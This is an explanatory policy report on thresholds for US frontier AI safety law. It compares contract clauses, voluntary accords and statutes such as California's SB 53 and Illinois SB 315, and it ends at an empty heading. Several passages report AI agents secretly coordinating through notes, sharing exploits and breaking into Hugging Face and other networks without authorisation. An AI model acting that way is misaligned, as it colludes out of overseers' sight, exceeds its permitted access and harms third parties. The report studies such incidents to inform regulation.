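# Which AI developers should safety law cover? Thresholds that apply with or without government contracts

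## Three ways a government can place safety duties on an AI developer

Frontier AI safety law is the set of legal duties that governments place on companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These duties are meant to prevent large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on its own, or escaping its developer's control. The models that qualify as frontier change as the technology improves, so each law needs its own definition of which ones it covers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are the best-known American companies likely to be covered under any of these definitions.

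A government can write safety duties into its contracts to buy AI, ask developers to accept them voluntarily, or pass a law that binds every developer above some threshold, whoever its customers are. All three routes can include the same duties, such as an outside audit, but they differ in which companies must comply and what happens to a company that doesn't.

### A developer with no government customers

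Suppose a company called Calder trains a model as capable as any on the market. It sells subscriptions to businesses and the public, and it has never sold anything to a government.

A contract-based duty is a condition of selling to the government. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of US federal agencies, has written such a clause for AI purchases. A supplier that breaks the condition risks losing the contract and perhaps later ones. Calder has no government contract, so the condition does not apply to it. If Calder bid for government work, it would have to accept the terms, but it could escape them by giving up that work.

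A voluntary agreement applies to Calder only if Calder signs it. The heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as a largely voluntary set of measures, such as internal and external auditors. Calder could have declined to sign without legal penalty.

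A general duty applies to Calder as soon as Calder fits the law's description of a covered developer. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, bars a large developer from building, releasing or running a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. Calder's activity in Illinois brings it under the law, whether or not it sells to the state. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Those sums are modest for the companies covered, since $3 million is 0.6% of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which the heavier duties begin. But the other two routes give a state no penalty to use against a company that stays out of them.

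General duties have their own difficulties. A purchasing office knows who its suppliers are and may set terms simply because it is the customer. A legislature needs legal authority over companies it has no dealings with, and a written test that identifies the right ones, including companies that do not yet exist.

### Who has duties, and which safeguards apply

The coverage threshold is the test that determines which models or developers have duties at all. Ideally it would depend on how dangerous a model is, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, and measuring it afterwards takes expert testing. Lawmakers therefore use a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for danger, much as a speed limit uses speed to stand in for dangerous driving.

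The usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts by multiplying the number of chips, the speed each one sustains, and the length of the run. If Calder has 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws, in about 29 days.

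The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the developers it covers in steps. It first defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can take on many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

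The duties therefore fall into two tiers. With a model above the threshold and $200 million in revenue, Calder would have to give California a basic report on each model it releases, promptly report serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If its revenue rose to $600 million in 2027, the heavier duties would begin in 2028.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help with a biological weapon, at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. SB 53 sets the coverage threshold in the statute but leaves the capability thresholds to the companies. Each large developer must describe how it defines and tests for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations based on the results. For example, Calder might decide that if its model can guide a novice through producing a pathogen,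 it will tighten security around the model and add a block on such requests before release. Another company could choose a different or vaguer threshold and still comply with the statute.

A model can cross one kind of threshold without crossing the other. If a model over the computing threshold turns out to be harmless, its developer still has paperwork to do but little risk to mitigate. A model under that threshold may have a dangerous ability that SB 53 does not require its developer to look for. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose serious catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

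### What the duties are

Four duties recur in the laws and bills, though few of them contain all four:

- A safety framework is a public document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and which it must then follow.
- A model report accompanies each new release and covers the model's intended uses and, for large developers, the results of the risk assessments.
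- An incident report tells a public authority, within a fixed time, that something has gone seriously wrong.
- An independent audit is an outside examiner's check on whether the developer has complied with its obligations.

Most of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which California and Illinois word almost identically. Both define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Both definitions exclude lawful activity of the federal government and information that is already public in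 much the same form elsewhere.

California defines a reportable "critical safety incident" narrowly. If thieves copied Calder's model weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, the theft would count only if it led to death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts even if nobody is injured, but only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

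Some duties begin before Calder sells anything. SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of models it has not released. A large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of the risk from that use, by default every three months. A purchase contract could not easily impose duties at this stage, because the government has no product to buy yet.

### From the 2023 order to the state laws

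The first broad American attempt at a general duty was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from developers training models above a computing threshold. President Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office in January 2025, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports, and this ended the reporting requirement.

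The European Union imposed safety duties through legislation. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later, with additional duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters, so it would apply to Calder if Calder sold subscriptions in France.

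That same August, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required written safety protocols, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting among other things that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. A working group of experts then reported to him on frontier AI policy. On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, which cites the group's work and mainly requires disclosure. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected SB 53 to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States when it took effect.

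The legislature also explained why it moved from voluntary commitments to a statute. It wrote in its findings that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The bill offers no comparison of companies to support this account.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315, which Wilson Sonsini describes as largely modelled on the other two.

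| Law | Signed | Duties begin | Deadline for incident reports | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | Yes, from 2028 |

In California and Illinois, the deadline drops to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Illinois is the first US state to require this kind of audit by law. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Connecticut has a narrower law that uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and protects employees who report dangers.

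Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three main state laws a de facto national standard because the developers they cover operate nationwide. That seems right for the requirements the three laws share. It is less clearly right for the audit, which only Illinois requires and which, in Wilson Sonsini's view, may leave the Illinois law more exposed to a federal challenge than the others.

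### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a statute on frontier AI safety. The executive branch has preferred voluntary arrangements, including a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations that Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists alongside the September accord.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model, including internal use, if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is far more restrictive. It would bar the release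 of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. It defines superintelligence partly by what a system can do, such as breaking into secured systems or continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical means to turn their systems off.

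In the Senate, the Republican majority leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a "duty of care" for AI developers. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, a decision the company could contest in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

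A duty of care would go further than the state laws do. If Calder published a weak safety framework and followed it faithfully, it would have a good case that it was complying with SB 53. Under a duty of care, an official or a judge could find the framework itself inadequate. But these terms come from unnamed aides and lobbyists, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted in mid-September that the negotiators had published no text. By the end of that month the talks had stalled, according to both Cruz and Klobuchar in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, and he has since said he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

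One unsettled point is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The Senate proposal would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, including nuclear and biological weapons. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is reworking that bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte has not signed on to her changes. Under Trahan's version, Calder could still face Illinois's audit unless the federal one were stricter, whereas the Senate version might have ended the Illinois audit.

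Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. AP reported on December 4 that there was still no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. In September, Trump said existing authorities were adequate, which Reuters took as a hint that he would not sign new rules. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if all Democrats voted to override, they would need up to 31 Republican representatives and up to 11 Republican senators.

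## The case for relying on contracts, voluntary agreements and rules on use

President Trump's claim that existing authorities are adequate is part of a broader case against general duties. Most people who make this case accept that frontier models can be dangerous. They argue that the government can manage the danger through its own contracts, voluntary agreements with the few companies involved, and penalties for people who use AI to do harm. In their view, a statute covering every powerful model would add little protection and give officials a lot of power.

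The Trump administration is the most important supporter of this position. When the White House announced its accord with developers in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in New Delhi that he favours regulating AI sector by sector, MeriTalk reported. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also oppose broad powers over models, but they distrust the administration's informal methods. Governor Newsom used much of the argument for regulating uses when he vetoed California's SB 1047, although he wanted some kind of safety law.

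### The government as a customer

The General Services Administration (GSA) was acting as a customer, so it needed no new statute to issue a clause on September 28, 2026 for contracts involving large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is a "class deviation", or departure from GSA's own purchasing regulations. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes it as policy until GSA rescinds it or codifies it through formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19 for new solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

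Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* explain how to tell whether the clause applies. In effect, a contracting officer asks:

1. Is the government buying an LLM, or a system in which an LLM is a "material feature"? If not, the clause does not apply.
2. Will government data go directly into the model or come out of it? Government data includes whatever the government or someone acting for it submits, and the model's outputs, but not metadata or logs.
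3. Does an exclusion apply? One exclusion is for a contractor's internal systems that the government neither receives nor accesses. The other is for commercial products in which the LLM is incidental. In both cases the clause "self-deletes", which means that it drops out of the contract unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise.

Suppose a software firm sells a federal agency a research assistant that runs on Calder's model. The model is a material feature and the agency's questions are government data, so the firm must comply with the clause. If Calder's servers process those questions, the firm must also pass the relevant terms down to Calder as a subcontractor, even though Calder has never dealt with the government. If the firm only uses Calder's model to prepare its own invoices, neither company has duties under the clause. FedScoop reports that Bruce Andrews of Nvidia argued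 for this approach during the consultation, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

A contractor that has to comply must notify the government of certain events:

| Event | Deadline for notice |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing an LLM | 30 calendar days in advance |
| The model's provider retires the model | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
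| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor knows of it |
| Security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates until resolved |

Other terms cover the model and the government's data. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that the contractor must give the agency commercially reasonable means of human oversight and disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request. The contractor may not train models on government data unless the contract allows it. When the contract ends, it must delete that data and any model weights it fine-tuned for the government.

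The government may run its own automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time. If it terminates the contract for cause, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the affected order.

Most of these are terms a careful buyer would set to protect its own information. A contractor must report a break-in that may expose an agency's files, but learning that its model can help someone design a pathogen would not by itself trigger any of the deadlines in the table. The government's tests can cover "safety", which might include such abilities. A bad result would let an agency stop using the model, but the contractor could still sell it to everyone else.

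### Voluntary review before release

The administration relies on agreements with developers to address dangers to people outside the government. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House had postponed a signing planned for May 21 over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from up to 90 in the May draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

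The process begins with classified tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, the results help the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it ahead of general release so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

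A developer that declines to take part in the executive order's voluntary regime breaks no rule. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order does direct the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled cybercrime. This fits the administration's preference for pursuing people who misuse AI.

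In early August, officials presented the detailed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House but chose not to publish it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) pieced together its contents from other reports and people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but one of her sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risks" was clearly defined. It appears to exclude models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Developers of those models worry that customers will prefer products the government has reviewed.

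Calder can estimate its training compute in advance, but it cannot run a classified test, so it would not know whether its model was covered until the NSA director decided.

Lawyers disagree less about the order's terms than about where it might lead. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but backed by significant institutional machinery, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says it could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, shares the administration's dislike of regulation, but he told Nolan that it was building a "de facto licensing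 regime" that looked likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 is officially titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign.

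The document is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
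- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which might later be incorporated into laws or regulations. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, until the signatories agree on standards, decide for itself what counts as passing.

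The accord provides no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement, and Trump relied on the signatories' sense of obligation and on what he called "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the terms as "police yourselves". A company that publicly claimed safeguards it did not have might face a deception claim under consumer law, but the commitments are so general that a breach would be hard to prove.

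Membership has also changed from one agreement to the next. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants in President Biden's 2023 commitments. Only four of those seven signed in 2026. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI have separately agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for evaluation.

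### How quickly the terms can change

The best argument for these arrangements is that they can be made quickly. Duball writes that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the AI principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House task force report. A statute based on that report might have been out of date too. The accord came less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and it includes a commitment on that kind of behaviour.

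Officials met the signatories again on December 3 to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. If the companies meet these dates, all six will have outside auditors at work about a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins.

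Informal terms can also weaken quickly. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of the contract clause, told contracting officers to put the clause into all contracts for AI capabilities and banned AI components made or controlled by non-American entities. The industry objected, and by June GSA had dropped the ban. By September it had also added the two exclusions and narrowed the meaning of government data, all within seven months. Some of the changes look sensible, since few people would want a full set of AI terms in a contract for software that happens to include a chatbot, but if the terms had been in a statute, a legislature would have had to vote on the changes.

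### Regulating uses instead of models

Another argument is that harm comes from what people do with AI, and the law already forbids most of it. A criminal who uses Calder's model to impersonate a bank commits fraud, just as he would if he used a telephone. On this view, rules should be strictest where a mistake would hurt someone, as in medicine or lending, and specialist regulators usually know those fields better than an AI regulator would. A model that drafts emails would need no special supervision, however large it is.

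SB 1047 took the opposite approach. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and placed duties on companies that supply computing power for training.

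Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He argued that it would have applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. He also thought that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. Finally, he objected that the bill was not based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

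Newsom's veto is better evidence against strict duties based on size than against general duties altogether. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe, called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and said that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. His point about small models is a reason to cover more developers. A year later he signed SB 53, which still uses a computing threshold but requires much less of the companies above it.

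The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that rules on use come too late. He argued that once a company has developed a system unsafely, nobody can enforce legal restrictions on its users, "let alone on the systems themselves". This seems too strong for ordinary crime, since police catch some fraudsters and the threat of prison deters others. The argument is stronger for an attack that kills many people before anyone can trace the attacker, or for a system that acts without instructions from any user.

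### The attack on Hugging Face

That last possibility arose in July 2026, when autonomous agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Autonomous agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Nolan's summary, two OpenAI researchers told a security conference in August that the trouble began in early May. Agents that struggled with their assigned tasks started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and over time they used the notes to share partial exploits and hand work to each other. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

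The GSA clause did not exist yet, and it would not have applied anyway. OpenAI was testing its own systems, so the government was not buying anything and no government data was involved.

Trump had already signed the June order, but his officials did not present the framework until August. Even a finished framework probably would not have caught the agents, because the government reportedly wants models as close to launch as possible, and at least one model in the incident was unreleased and still being tested. The framework may limit employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, but the agents had been coordinating for weeks by the time of the attack.

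The accord fits this case much better. OpenAI has now promised controls that keep its models from hacking systems in unintended ways, and an outside auditor would check them. If the accord had been in force in July, the attack would have been strong evidence that OpenAI's controls had failed. It would then have been up to OpenAI's own team and board to fix the problem.

Supporters of existing law can reply that OpenAI faces legal consequences anyway. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI over the incident, according to reports that the Cato Institute cites. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm have brought a class action in San Francisco under California's computer-access law. Such laws apply to Calder as well as OpenAI, whether or not Calder has a government contract, has signed an accord or has a model above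 10^26 operations. If a court awarded large damages, such laws might also deter developers better than the $1 million that Illinois can seek for a first violation.

How much they deter depends on what courts decide. Criminal hacking laws usually require that a person broke in knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have ordered the attack. The class action plaintiffs try to overcome this obstacle by arguing that the agents' autonomy is no defence. As Duball describes the filing, that argument relies on SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, so even the lawsuit under existing law draws some support from a general duty.

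Responsibility can be even harder to assign when several companies run a test together. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems after Irregular, an outside testing firm, misconfigured the test and accidentally gave the model internet access. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products, and complained that it was unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

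Existing law also acts late. Duball notes that *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. Such evidence could help a plaintiff show that the company was careless, but it became public only after the damage. General duties do not fully solve this problem either. SB 53 was in force in July, but a break-in that injured nobody may not count as a reportable incident under it.

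### Threats without rules

Cato scholars oppose broad powers over models partly because AI systems produce speech, and they argue that the First Amendment protects much of it. An official who can block a model as dangerous could use safety as a pretext to punish a company for answers the president dislikes. Cato argues that the current administration or a later one could use open-ended authority against a company it considers "too woke" or accuses of spreading misinformation.

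Contracts and existing laws carry the same risk. GSA's June draft required contractors to follow "unbiased AI principles" and barred them from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model. The final clause drops most of this language but still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Cato also reports that the FTC intends to treat ideological bias as a deceptive practice in some cases. A statute confined to mass casualties and major property damage could give officials less room to police ideology than either the contract clause or the FTC's authority does.

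Cato complains more broadly that voluntary agreements no longer seem voluntary when officials can punish a company for staying out. It cites the export controls that the administration imposed on Anthropic in June. It also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on AI, has said that the government would probably use such controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", and that it has many other tools. Cato calls this jawboning, the use of threats of official action to obtain something the law does not require. The evidence is thin, mainly one action and one official's remarks, but a company deciding whether to sign an agreement would have good reason to take both seriously.

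Companies also cannot tell how to comply. Cato observes that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether they have kept their commitments, and no threshold defines when they have failed. The executive does not have to publish its reasons, and Cato sees no way to appeal a decision that a model is unfit for release.

This complaint divides the opponents of general duties. The administration values informal agreements for their flexibility, while Cato wants written limits on the government, and only a legislature can make those limits last beyond one president. Responding to a proposal from Senator Maria Cantwell, Cato's Juan Londoño wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, provided that it is a single statute that displaces state laws. Under the present arrangements, Calder would be free to refuse if the task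 force asked it to delay a release, but it could not look up the possible consequences of refusing.

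## The case for duties that follow what a model can do

Supporters of general duties think the law should respond to the danger a model poses, and that a developer's customer list is a poor guide to that danger. If Calder's model can help someone make a biological weapon, the public faces much the same risk whether Calder sells to the army, to private businesses or to nobody. Supporters point to the people who would be hurt, to how companies respond to contract terms, and to how governments already treat substances such as plutonium and anthrax.

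### Harm to people outside the contract

A customer can protect itself to some extent by asking for test results, negotiating a warranty or buying from someone else. A hospital that never dealt with Calder has no such chance to protect itself before Calder's agents break into its network. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google carried out hundreds of such break-ins during 2026, at companies and public bodies in the United States and Australia.

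Deliberate misuse can hurt strangers too. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Anthropic reported shutting down several potential efforts by scientists to use its Claude model for research that might have led to biological weapons. A released pathogen could have infected people who had never used Claude. Model theft is another danger. In December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models face serious risks from state-backed hackers, and that the leading labs sit at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

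Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of AI-enabled terrorism for Harvard's Belfer Center, told the Harvard Gazette that whoever carries out a very large attack will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. A developer that controls all access to its model can filter requests and monitor users, and Casper thinks a company that uses all the available tools can make its model very secure against misuse. If he is right, the risk of such an attack depends more on the most careless developer than on the average one, and a government purchasing office may have no dealings with that developer.

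This is still a forecast. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the incidents the leading labs recently disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

Harm to strangers does not always justify advance duties. Bakeries and taxi firms hurt strangers, and the law mostly leaves the victims to sue. Lawsuits work less well when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Suppose Calder has $300 million in assets, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, so society would gain from any safeguard that removed the risk for less than that. But Calder can lose only the $300 million it has, so the same safeguard is worth at most $300,000 a year to its shareholders. For property damage, the gap is smaller if the company is as rich as Google.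 But money cannot reverse deaths, and nobody can sue over an attack that investigators fail to trace.

### Walking away from the terms

A contract condition binds a company only as long as it wants to keep the contract. If federal sales bring Calder $10 million in profit a year and a safety condition would cost $15 million, Calder is better off if it stops selling to the government. If the profit were $50 million, it would stay. The companies that leave also tend to be those with poor safeguards, because they would save the most by leaving, while companies that already pay for good safeguards can meet the condition at little extra cost.

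Most of the largest developers are unlikely to stop selling to the government over a modest contract condition, and the GSA clause reaches some companies indirectly through their customers. Developers can also avoid general duties. Calder could stop serving Illinois, or keep its next training run just below 10^26 operations. But a developer would lose far more business by leaving a national market than by giving up one customer, even a large one.

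Bills in Congress therefore use commerce of any kind to define what they cover. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, covers anyone who produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, even if they have only taken steps to start a training run. The bill also counts an open-source release as deployment, so giving a model away would not exempt its developer. The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) likewise concerns frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce".

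### Who pays for the safeguards

If only contractors have safety duties, their competitors can undercut them, though by how much depends on the duty. A rule about storing an agency's data affects only the agency's version of the product, so Calder can add the cost to the agency's bill. Stronger security around the model's weights protects every copy, so Calder would have to either charge the government a great deal more or raise prices for businesses that could buy from a rival without that expense.

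The complaint about cost therefore has some merit for safeguards on the model itself, but little for most of the GSA clause, which mainly protects data. It is also the weakest part of the case, because a legislature could make competition equally fair by imposing no safety duties on anyone. The reason to extend the cost to every powerful developer has to be the harm their models could do. General duties will also make some developers pay to test models that prove harmless.

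A general duty also lets government agencies add their own terms by contract. If Calder ran its model on a classified military network, the Defense Department might reasonably want vetted staff and special hardware. A company that sells subscriptions to florists would need neither, although both companies' models could help with the same pathogen.

### The comparison with plutonium and anthrax

US federal law already regulates some dangerous things by what they can do. Power companies and universities alike generally need a licence to hold more than small amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium, as does anyone else. A laboratory that keeps anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, regardless of who funds its work.

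Even these systems depend partly on who is involved. The Energy Department largely regulates its own nuclear weapons sites. Much federal oversight of risky pathogen experiments has worked through conditions on research grants, which do not bind a company that pays for its own experiments, just as the GSA clause does not bind Calder.

The nuclear comparison supports the claim that a developer's duties should not depend on who its customers are, but it gives little help with writing a threshold. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, and an inspector can check the amount by weighing it. A figure such as 10^26 operations measures the computation used to train a model, but people have to test the model to learn whether it can design a pathogen.

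Plutonium is also scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. A licensing system can track each kilogram of plutonium, but there is no good way to track every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights. Checking a model before release is more valuable as a result, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

A model's useful and dangerous abilities are also harder to separate. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes how the company handles severe risks, OpenAI says it expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from the same biological, chemical and cyber abilities that it tracks as dangers. Pathogens are a better comparison because a laboratory may need a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine, and a virus can copy itself.

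The evidence for AI legislation also differs from what Congress had when it passed its first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, after two bombs had destroyed two cities. Legislators who act on AI now would be relying on break-ins, test results and forecasts.

People can accept duties based on what a model can do without expecting AI to rebel. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts that AI will soon act on motives of its own, and it likens many predictions of AI catastrophe to earlier alarms about the environment. But it argues that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". It expects the best remedies to be less sweeping than either the alarmed or their critics suppose, so its concern about what software can do does not amount to support for every bill described below.

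### How a capability trigger works

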